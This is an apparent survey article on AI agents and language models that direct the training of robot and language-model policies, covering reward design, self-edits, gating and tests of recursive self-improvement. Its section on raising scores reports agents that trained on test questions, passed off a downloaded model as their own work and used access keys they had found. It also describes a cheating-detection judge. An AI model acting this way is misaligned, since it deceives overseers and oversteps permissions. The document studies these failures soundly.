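Here $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy on $R$, and the *fitness* $F$ scores that policy on the task itself. For a robot hand that has to turn a cup, $F$ might be the share of attempts that succeed. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so $F$ alone would give it very little to learn from. $R$ adds partial credit, for example for moving the fingers closer to the cup.

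The search repeats four steps.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The program measures each policy's fitness, keeps the best reward, and records how each term of that reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this record and writes 16 revised rewards.

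The record helps GPT-4 locate a problem. If the distance term improves while the rotation term stays flat, the hand has learned to reach the cup but not to turn it.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all 9 tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

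Reading the results helped GPT-4 write better rewards. Two rounds of 16 rewards led to better policies than 32 rewards written at once. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the record of the individual reward terms, the average normalised score on the first collection fell by 28.6%.

The comparison with human experts is less controlled. Eureka ran five rounds per search and repeated the search five times, so it could train up to 400 policies per task. Nobody counted how many the human designers had trained. The human rewards also had an advantage, because engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit those rewards.

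In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through many turns after first practising turning it to random orientations. A hand trained on spinning from the start never completed a turn. Ma and colleagues chose this two-stage curriculum themselves, so Eureka directed only part of the training. People also have to supply the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance.

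### Better feedback and better search

A policy can get a high fitness score while behaving badly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. A policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The fitness function counted this as a success, so the problem wasn't visible in the numerical record.

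The RDA system divides the instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 then examines videos of each trained policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, describes what went wrong, and revises the reward. With the same language model and amount of compute as Eureka, RDA reached similar success rates on four humanoid tasks, and its policies followed the instructions more closely. GPT-4.1 graded how well the policies followed instructions, and it may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5.

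Other successors changed how the search explores. RF-Agent treats reward design as a tree search, and *$R^2E$* (2026) has the language model play several specialised roles in parallel. Each paper tends to test its additions on its own tasks, so it is hard to tell which additions work in general.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) addresses this by comparing six published methods with matched amounts of policy training. A method called REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards, did best on three of four sets of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid set. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. Of 30 individual design choices, only four clearly helped:

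- keeping the snapshot of the policy that scored highest on its own training reward
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness
- giving the language model a history of four turns

Later rounds of revision also brought smaller and smaller improvements, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

The same team then improved RDA through partly manual trial and error. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks, usually changing one choice at a time. The resulting method beat RDA, and a version that could also use the benchmark's own reward beat REvolve. Both results held on tasks not used in development. In this comparison, a short search over simple options gave better results than the elaborate procedures of earlier papers. A reasoning director should therefore have to beat such a search as well as a fixed recipe.

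### ENPIRE, a test on real robots

Reward-writing systems usually work in simulation, where resetting the scene takes almost no time. In *ENPIRE* (June 2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley gave coding agents real robots and let them change the whole training process.

First, people and agents build an environment that can run unattended. Safety limits end an attempt if the robot leaves a permitted region. A reset routine then returns the objects to a starting position, often the one just before the hardest step. In the pin task, for example, the robot starts with the pin already held above the hole. A coding agent writes an automatic success check from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. For pins, the check combines the camera image, the height of the hand and an estimate of force. For zip ties, it compares two camera views to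 avoid false alarms. People assess these tools and the agent revises them. Xiao and colleagues then lock the safety limits, reset routine and success check, so the agents can use them but not edit them.

In the next stage, the agents work on their own. There are up to eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own coding agent. The agent reads research papers, proposes a change, edits the code, runs the robot and studies the logs. It can choose imitation, reinforcement learning, hand-written control code or a mixture of these. The agents share their code and can copy changes that worked at another station.

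Xiao and colleagues gave the agents a working reinforcement-learning pipeline from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. On pin insertion, the agents reached 100% success sooner than that project's human-assisted method. This result is useful, but it measures how well agents can extend a pipeline that was already strong.

The paper's headline result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. A success means completing the task within eight attempts. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, then

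$$1-(1-p)^8 = 0.99$$

would require a $p$ of only about 44%. Real retries are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery matters for dexterous work. That is reasonable for pins, but less so for tasks where a first mistake breaks something.

For pin insertion, the agents also had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 94% has about a 5% chance of doing that in any given 50 episodes, and a higher chance if the agent keeps testing until it happens.

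The agents' hardest task was Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) solved it in simulation using hand-written control code, but two of them failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary from trial to trial. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex did best in most cases.

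More information didn't always make the agents faster. In a simplified version of Push-T, Codex succeeded soonest when it could inspect images directly. But it succeeded sooner with no access to images than with a separate image-reading tool, because repeated calls to the tool took time.

Adding robots shortened the search but used more robot time in total.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time |
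|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | From 5 to 16 robot-hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | From 1.5 to 5.3 robot-hours |

Eight robots were therefore only two to three times as fast as one. The tokens needed to succeed grew faster than the speed-up, and each robot spent more of its time idle while the agents read one another's work. An engineer with one robot and no deadline would do better to run the search slowly.

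### How much came from new ideas

NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows a timeline of one pin-insertion run, in which the agents tried more than 80 ideas over about three hours. The timeline labels six increases in the team's score.

| Label on the timeline | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mix demonstrations into online reinforcement learning | 3.8 |
| Penalise departures from demonstrated actions | 10.8 |
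| Re-evaluate | 12.5 |
| Adjust the weight of that penalty | 0.4 |
| Halve the batch size | 0.9 |
| Compensate for the controller | 1.3 |

The largest increase, 42% of the 29.7 points, came from re-evaluation. The page doesn't explain this step, but presumably an agent measured an existing policy again and got a higher score. The paper's account of the run doesn't mention re-evaluation and describes the penalty, known as behaviour-cloning regularisation, as the most important idea.

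The scoring method may explain the increase. The curve shows the average of each agent's *best* success rate. If this means the best so far, a high measurement raises the curve and a low one leaves it unchanged, so retesting the same policy can push the curve up. For example, if a policy succeeds 80% of the time and each test has 50 episodes, the standard error is 5.7 points and the best of five tests would average about 87%. The three smallest increases in the table are also far below that standard error, so they could easily be noise.

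The penalty may well have been a real improvement, since the final policy had to pass a strict test. But the experiments can't show how much the agents' reasoning contributed. Xiao and colleagues compared different agents and different fleet sizes, but they didn't compare the agents with a random search over the same training options.

### Directing the training of language models

Experiments with language models come closer to that comparison. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), the same model directs the training and is trained. The method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads new material and writes a *self-edit*, which consists of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The system then uses the self-edit to fine-tune a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the system tests the copy and trains the original model to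 write more self-edits like the ones that helped.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried this on puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few coloured grids. After the outer loop had trained it, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Before this training, 8 of 40 (20%) did. A recipe designed by people solved every puzzle, partly because the team had kept only puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the best settings.

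In their other test, a model was trained on a passage and then answered questions about it without access to the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

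SEAL learned to write notes about as useful as those of a much larger model. With 200 passages, the lead of its notes over the untrained model's shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. When the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The method also needs a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

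SEAL's notes follow a human-written instruction that asks for implications of the passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write that instruction and choose the main training settings. Every method tested 750 self-edits per round, so the comparison between a director that chooses its strategy and a fixed one is fairly direct. The model's instructions peaked at 45.1% accuracy, while the best human instruction, which asks the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, reached 50.3%.

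The model's instructions also soon became very similar. Showing it the best and worst earlier instructions helped briefly, then made the later ones even more alike. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, so a stronger model might do better.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger agents more freedom. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test. In one case, reading the logs let an agent recover from a timeout that would have ended a fixed script. Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model to write code on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

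The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven tests, while the companies' trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when their prompts included worked examples, so part of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models the expected answer format. An agent could beat the companies on narrow targets. One trained a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while the official version, which has to be good at many other things, scored 67%. These figures date from March 2026, and newer agents may do better.

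### Raising the score without improving the policy

In Rank and colleagues' experiments, some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Others used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure this behaviour, suggests that ambiguous instructions may contribute to it.

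Even an honest director can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes humanoid tasks in which the benchmark's own reward does this. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as the best trained policies. Of 67 trained policies, 9 scored above 75%, and two raters judged all 9 unnatural. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters belonged to the research team, but these cases are clear-cut.

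A director that keeps whatever raises the score will tend to keep such behaviour. With the dock robot's faulty sensor, it might even build a curriculum around bumping walls, and a director that reasoned better could produce a worse policy.

Noise can mislead a director even when the reward is correct. Suppose the dock robot's policy reaches the dock in time in 80% of episodes. The director tries 20 changes to the training code, none of which makes any difference, and tests each resulting policy on 50 episodes. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average. The director then adopts a useless change and may write a plausible explanation of why it worked. If the next round builds on that explanation, the error also affects what the director tries later.

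### Locked checks and hidden tests

Locking the success check stops a director from loosening it. In ENPIRE, for example, an agent can't count a pin halfway into the hole as a success. SEAL also gets its test questions from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions so that it could learn from unlabelled text, but the model could then earn reward by writing easy ones.

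A lock also preserves any mistake in the check. In ENPIRE, people record the example successes and failures before the policy exists, so the recordings can't include tricks that the policy discovers later. Retries make this worse. If a check wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, a policy that always fails will still pass within eight attempts

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

of the time. Training can then reinforce whatever fooled the check.

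Hidden tests correct for lucky scores. If the dock robot's director has to submit one policy for 50 new episodes, a policy that scored 90% by luck will score 80% on average. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they trained five new policies with each final reward before reporting its score.

A hidden evaluation protects less each time the director learns a result from it and uses that result to choose again. According to *BAITBENCH*, the evaluation file that PostTrainBench gives its agents runs on the benchmark's test set. An agent can therefore pick the model that happens to score best on the test set without ever training on a test question.

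Testing on new episodes doesn't help if the test has the same flaw as the reward. A humanoid that earns points for hopping backwards will earn them in hidden episodes too. Catching this requires a different kind of measurement, such as contact force for the scratching robot. Video is only a partial substitute. Human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on a set of tabletop tasks, but only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. People also made new videos after noticing that a vision-language model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

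Rank and colleagues use a language model as a judge to detect cheating, and give flagged runs the untrained model's score. This penalty deters an agent only if the judge catches enough cases. Suppose honest work would score 20 points, undetected cheating 60 and detected cheating 7.5. Cheating then has a higher expected score than honest work unless the judge catches more than about 76% of cases.

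### The argument for deliberate learning

All these systems choose data, rewards or code, but leave the learning to an ordinary update rule. *Against RL*, an essay by Elicit, a company that builds AI research tools, argues that the update itself should involve deliberation. It calls current training "System 1 learning" because a simple, fixed rule determines how each example changes the weights. In "System 2 learning", the system would first work out which changes in belief the data justify.

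The essay's example is a new product feature that few people use. A good team would learn a lot from this one failure by asking whether users never wanted it, the design was confusing, or the feature ran too slowly. If earlier prototype tests had shown that people wanted it, the team could rule out the first explanation.

The dock robot could benefit in the same way. If it takes 100 steps because someone has left a ladder across a doorway, ordinary reinforcement learning would make the actions in that episode less likely, including good ones. A deliberate learner could decide that the ladder is temporary and leave the navigation policy unchanged. This would be especially useful on real robots, where each episode takes time.

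Elicit also objects that reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder to read and that blind search for reward leads to misaligned behaviour. The evidence for deliberation as a remedy is mixed. The agents in PostTrainBench could reason at length about training, and some used this ability to cheat. An agent trying to raise its score has a reason to exploit a faulty sensor, but if it were trying to work out what the reading is evidence of, it would have a reason to discard it. Elicit's proposal therefore depends on which aim the learner has, and the essay doesn't explain how to train a system to prefer the second.

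The essay also leaves the mechanism open, though it accepts that any replacement must turn more computing power into better results and be able to find surprising solutions, as reinforcement learning has done in Go. Deliberate changes are hard to make when a network stores everything it knows in weights that nobody can read. The conclusion that the ladder was temporary fits in one sentence, but no one knows which of a policy's millions of weights to change to reflect it. Elicit suggests that the larger system could learn while its language models stay fixed, for example by keeping its conclusions in a form that people can inspect. A fast policy has no time to consult such a record at every step, so someone would still have to distil the conclusions into its weights, probably with the kind of update that the essay proposes to replace.

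## Keeping both layers stable and testing whether direction helps

When one of the reasoning layer's conclusions changes the policy's weights, the policy behaves differently, and the layer's other conclusions about it may no longer be true. The policy has a similar problem, because its training data come from a reasoning layer whose conclusions are still changing.

### Two learners that chase each other

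HIRO had half of this problem, because its manager's records went out of date as the worker improved. A training director and its policy affect each other. The director chooses practice tasks based on the policy's results, and those results depend on the tasks it chose earlier.

A small invented example shows how the pair can become unstable. Let $y$ be how far the practice difficulty is above its best level, and let $x$ be how far the policy's habits have shifted to match. At each step, both numbers change:

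$$x \leftarrow x + a\,(y - x), \qquad y \leftarrow y + b\,(2y - 3x)$$

The policy drifts towards habits that suit the current difficulty. When the difficulty is too high, the director raises it further because hard tasks look informative (the $2y$ term), but lowers it as the policy's habits get worse (the $-3x$ term). If the policy has time to settle, $x$ equals $y$, so the director's change is $-by$ and the excess difficulty shrinks. But if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the director has raised the difficulty too far by the time the damage appears, and then it overcorrects. The swings grow by about 5% per step. With $b$ at 0.01 and $a$ still at 0.1, both $x$ and $y$ fade to zero.

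Practice scores are a poor guide to whether this is happening. Suppose the dock robot succeeds on 90% of easy layouts and 40% of hard ones, and practises them in a ratio of 80 to 20. Its practice score is 80%. After some training it succeeds on 92% and 50%, but the director has moved to an even mix, so the score falls to 71%. The policy has improved on both kinds of layout, so a director that treats the lower score as a failure would undo a good change. A higher score can mislead just as easily. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that easier sampling can raise success without broadening what the robot can do.

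Scores are even less reliable if the judge is learning too. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe a simulated robot agent that saved its own program for checking success. Of the 699 later attempts the program passed, 91% had failed. That run ended at 4.6% success, while two sibling runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs can't show how often this happens, but they show how a bad judge can lead a system to count failures as successes.

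### Changing the upper layer slowly

The standard remedy is *two-timescale learning*, in which both layers learn at once but the upper one takes much smaller steps. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) introduces it as a way to avoid running an inner loop almost to convergence before each outer update. If the lower layer's step size at update $n$ is $a(n)$ and the upper layer's is $b(n)$, the usual conditions are

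$$\sum_n a(n) = \sum_n b(n) = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \big(a(n)^2 + b(n)^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{b(n)}{a(n)} \to 0$$

The infinite sums let each layer move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. The last condition separates the two speeds, so the lower layer learns as if the upper one were fixed, and the upper layer learns as if the lower one had already adapted. In the example above, this separation lets the director treat $x$ as equal to $y$.

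*Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* uses step sizes proportional to $n^{-a}$ and $n^{-b}$, with $\tfrac12 < a < b < 1$. If the exponent is 0.6 for the lower layer and 0.9 for the upper layer, the upper layer's step is about 1/8 of the lower layer's at update 1,000 and about 1/63 at update 1,000,000.

The basic theory assumes that the lower layer would settle at a single point if the upper layer stopped moving. But a neural network can settle at many points, and engineers often keep its learning rate constant. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) extends the analysis to cases where one or both layers never settle. For a robot, the condition is better treated as advice about the layers' relative speed than as a guarantee.

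A reasoning director also doesn't make small changes. It may leave a reward alone for a day and then rewrite all of it. Even if it changes the reward rarely, it has to wait until the policy has adapted before judging the new one. This is close to the older method of running the inner loop nearly to convergence, and like that method, it makes each change take a long time.

### Fixed tests, gates and rollback

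The simplest practical safeguard is to evaluate on a fixed mix of tasks. On the original 80-to-20 mix, the dock robot's score would have risen from 80% to 83.6%, and the director would have kept its change.

A *gate* uses such a test to decide whether to adopt an update. In one experiment that Luo and colleagues review, a language model repeatedly revised the software around a robot agent. Accepting every revision made the agent worse within a few rounds. Keeping the current version unless a new one beat it raised success on held-out simulated tasks from 51% to 67%, using 100 attempts per round. In another simulated study, a system that adopted a retrained policy only after verifying an improvement reached 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule.

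Gates can also reject too many updates. If two versions each get 100 attempts and succeed about half the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points will often look like a loss. Luo and colleagues describe a simple simulated pushing task on which a cautious gate admitted no updates. In separate runs, adopting every update led to better learning than using either of the two gates tested. Presumably a gate helps when many proposed updates are harmful, as they were in the software experiment, and slows learning when most are good.

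Engineers can also limit the size of each update, so that a mistake does less damage before a test catches it. They can return to an earlier version too, but they have to restore everything that depends on the policy. If the dock robot goes back to last week's weights but keeps this week's alarm threshold, its alarms will be unreliable. As Luo and colleagues point out, restoring software doesn't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper, so engineers have to set limits on physical trials before running them.

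### The learner and the improver

These safeguards keep training from going wrong, but they don't show whether the director is any good. Han and colleagues offer a useful way to separate the two issues. They write the robot's policy, models and skills as a *learner* $x$. Everything that selects experience, constructs feedback, produces updates and accepts changes is the *improver* $\varphi$. With experience $D_t$ in round $t$, the two change as follows:

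$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The first equation is ordinary training, in which $U$ applies the current improver to the learner. In the second, $R$ revises the improver. With a fixed recipe, $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$. When a revised improver goes on to train the learner, Han and colleagues call the process *recursive self-improvement*. Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on its job. For example, a world model belongs to the learner when it plans the robot's route and to the improver when it generates training data.

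They define four levels of evidence, which the dock robot can illustrate.

| Level | Claim | What the dock robot would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within a task | It avoids a chair after bumping into it, then loses the adjustment at the next reset |
| L1 | Lasting gain in ability | It reaches the dock faster in later, independent episodes |
| L2 | Inherited change to the process | The system rewrites its rule for choosing practice layouts, keeps the new rule and trains with it |
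| L3 | Verified gain from the improver | From the same starting policy and on matched budgets, the new rule produces a larger improvement on independent tests than the old one |

L2 says nothing about benefit. A director that replaces a good rule with a bad one and keeps using it has met the definition.

The levels apply to particular claims, so the survey compares 23 systems by what each one changes and what its evaluation should examine, without ranking them. Its descriptions still suggest which level each claim fits. Zeva adapts from the history of its current interaction, which mostly fits L0. RECAP uses robot experience to update a policy under a fixed learning procedure, as L1 requires. Eureka's rewards and ENPIRE's training code carry over into later training, so they are examples of L2 process changes, although much of the surrounding system stays fixed. Han and colleagues take designs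 for testing L3 mainly from software agents such as Dream-RSI and Escher-Loop, which evaluate the programs that produce later solutions.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard for recursion. What a system learns from past repairs must improve its next revision of the learning procedure, and the improved improver must then help improve itself. They find that no physical study they reviewed has isolated such a gain. To test whether a reasoning director beats a fixed recipe, the much less demanding L3 comparison is enough, with the director in place of the revised improver and the recipe in place of the old one.

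### What before-and-after results leave open

Han and colleagues also collect results from within single studies. The figures below are success rates in per cent, except SHAPER's, which are accuracy on questions about simulated scenes.

| System | What changed | Reference | Updated | What the reference was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiRSI | Choice of training data | 59.3 | 79.9 | Data collected without adapting the choice |
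| FIND | A small corrective policy | 55.0 | 71.9 | The base policy alone |
| RoboCoach | Skill policies | 13.3 | 75.0 | The skills before coaching |
| Motus2 | Action parameters | 65.0 | 72.5 | The same model before the change |
| Learning While Deploying | A policy shared by a fleet | 92.0 | 97.0 | Training on recorded data only |
| RPG | Skill library | 65.0 | 92.5 | The initial library |
| SHAPER | Software that runs the skills | 41.1 | 49.8 | The same skills with earlier software |

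Most rows compare a system with an earlier version of itself, so they show that the update helped but not that it helped more than another use of the same resources would have. Some gains are also small for the number of tests, such as Motus2's 7.5 points, which are 3 extra successes in 40 attempts. EmbodiRSI comes closest to testing whether direction helps, because it compares two ways of choosing data that both ended with 400 retained examples per subtask. However, Han and colleagues warn that methods that retain the same amount of data can still differ in the resources needed to collect it.

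*RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a more informative comparison than its table row shows. It splits long tasks into skills such as picking and pressing, each with its own small set of adjustable weights. A world model simulates the robot attempting a task, and a progress judge records the first skill that runs out of time. The system repeats each simulation with three random seeds and accepts the diagnosis only if at least two runs agree. It then asks people to demonstrate the two skill-and-subtask pairs that stall most often, and trains only the matching weights.

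With 150 extra demonstrations, RoboCoach raised success on a Franka robot arm from 13.3% to 75.0%. A baseline that spread the same number of demonstrations evenly reached 30.0%. On a second robot, RoboCoach reached 83.8% and the baseline 47.5%. But the baseline also trained one shared set of weights, while RoboCoach trained separate ones. When Liu and colleagues gave both arrangements the same targeted demonstrations in simulation, the separate weights scored 3.4 points higher on one set of tasks and 13.2 higher on another. Some of the 45-point lead on the Franka arm therefore probably comes from the separate weights. Isolating the effect of choosing which skills to train would require training the separate weights on evenly spread demonstrations. RoboCoach also picks skills by counting failures, so its success is at least as much evidence for a good score-based teacher as for a reasoning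 one.

### A test that could settle it

Following a single director through a long run can't settle the question, because the policy and the director change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a two-state example. Suppose any director gains 0.1 from a policy in state A and 0.8 from a policy in state B, and both policies start with a score of zero. If the early director works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, though the two are equally capable. Matching the policies' starting scores would not reveal the difference between A and B, so both directors have to start from the same policy.

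Such tests are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported a related comparison, but only 4 compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the original and updated improvers each worked on a copy of the same released system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for the same kind of controlled comparison.

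For a fast policy, the test could use copies of the same starting policies and four ways of directing their training:

- a fixed recipe that engineers have tuned on other tasks
- tasks drawn at random
- a simple teacher that picks tasks by a score such as $p(1-p)$
- a reasoning director that can choose tasks, rewards and settings

For each method $\varphi$, the quantity to measure is the gain

$$G(\varphi) = J(x_\varphi) - J(x_0)$$

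where $x_0$ is the starting policy, $x_\varphi$ is the policy after the method has used its budget, and $J$ is the score on hidden tests. If the reasoning director beats random tasks but only ties with the score-based teacher, choosing tasks helps and reasoning about them adds nothing measurable. The gains themselves matter as well as the differences, since a director can beat its rivals while every policy gets worse.

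Han and colleagues recommend two versions of such a test. In the first, every method trains on the same data, which isolates how well each one uses experience. In the second, each method collects its own data within the same limits, so the results also reflect how well it chooses what to practice. A director that helps mainly by picking tasks could look useless in the first version and excellent in the second.

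The matched budget must also include simulated practice, resets and the trials that a method discards. Computation is hard to match because a fixed recipe can't use tokens for reasoning. It is probably fairest to let the other methods use the same amount of computing power for more simulated practice or for tuning their settings. Researchers should freeze all four methods before the final comparison.

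No choice during training should depend on the hidden tests, because selecting changes by their scores would let luck inflate the result. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a director tries 99 useless changes and adopts each one that beats its best score so far, on average it will adopt about 4, and its measured score will rise by about 2.5 standard errors. The final grader should also have different weaknesses from the training judge. If training has inflated the judge's scores by 10 points and the grader shares half of that bias, the hidden test will still overstate the gain by 5 points.

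In 1,000 ordinary episodes of the dock robot's test, only about 20 have unfamiliar layouts, which is too few to measure progress on those layouts. It would be better to run 500 episodes with familiar layouts and 500 with unfamiliar ones, then weight the results 98 to 2 to match how often each kind occurs.

Results vary between training runs, so each method needs several runs. Suppose final success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and the director's true advantage is 5 points. Detecting that advantage 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 16 runs per method. For their proposed test of recursion, Luo and colleagues estimate 1,200 practice attempts for four policies, or 300 each, not counting evaluation and resets. At 300 attempts per run, four methods with 16 runs each would need 19,200 attempts. If an attempt takes a minute, that is 320 robot-hours,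 or 40 hours on eight robots, the number that ENPIRE used.

### When directed training repays itself

Even if the director does better in such a test, whether to use it depends on what the robot already has. Suppose directed training takes 100,000 steps and teaches the dock robot most of the layouts it used to find unfamiliar, reducing unfamiliar layouts from 2% of episodes to 0.5%. The table gives the mean number of steps per episode, assuming engineers recalibrate the monitor after training to maintain its accuracy.

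| | Before training | After training | Saved per episode | Episodes to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 11.800 | 10.450 | 1.350 | 74,000 |
| Monitor with 90% catches, 5% false alarms | 10.515 | 10.316 | 0.199 | 500,000 |
| Perfect monitor | 10.100 | 10.025 | 0.075 | 1,330,000 |

Without a monitor, each layout the policy learns saves 90 steps every time that layout comes up. With a monitor, the planner already handles nine in ten of those layouts, so training mostly saves the 5 steps of planning. Good monitoring therefore makes further training less valuable. Training also reduces the monitor's value, from about 1.3 steps saved per episode to only 0.13.

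Without a monitor, a robot that docks 100 times a day would take two years to recover what the training used. With one, it would take nearly 14 years. A fleet of 100 robots sharing the policy would need about a week without a monitor and about 50 days with one. But the monitor lowers the value of training only on layouts where the planner works, because an alarm saves nothing if the planner fails too.

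These figures are for training as a whole, but a reasoning director deserves credit only for what it adds to a method that uses fewer steps. If a fixed recipe would have cut unfamiliar layouts to 1%, the director contributes only the last half a percentage point, which saves 0.45 steps per episode without the monitor and 0.07 with it. If the director's reasoning and experiments use an extra 20,000 steps, saving that many takes about 44,000 episodes without the monitor and 300,000 with it.

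All of this depends on recalibrating the monitor. If the new policy's unfamiliar activations raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the robot averages 10.8 steps per episode after training, up from 10.5 before, even though the policy has learned three quarters of the previously unfamiliar layouts.
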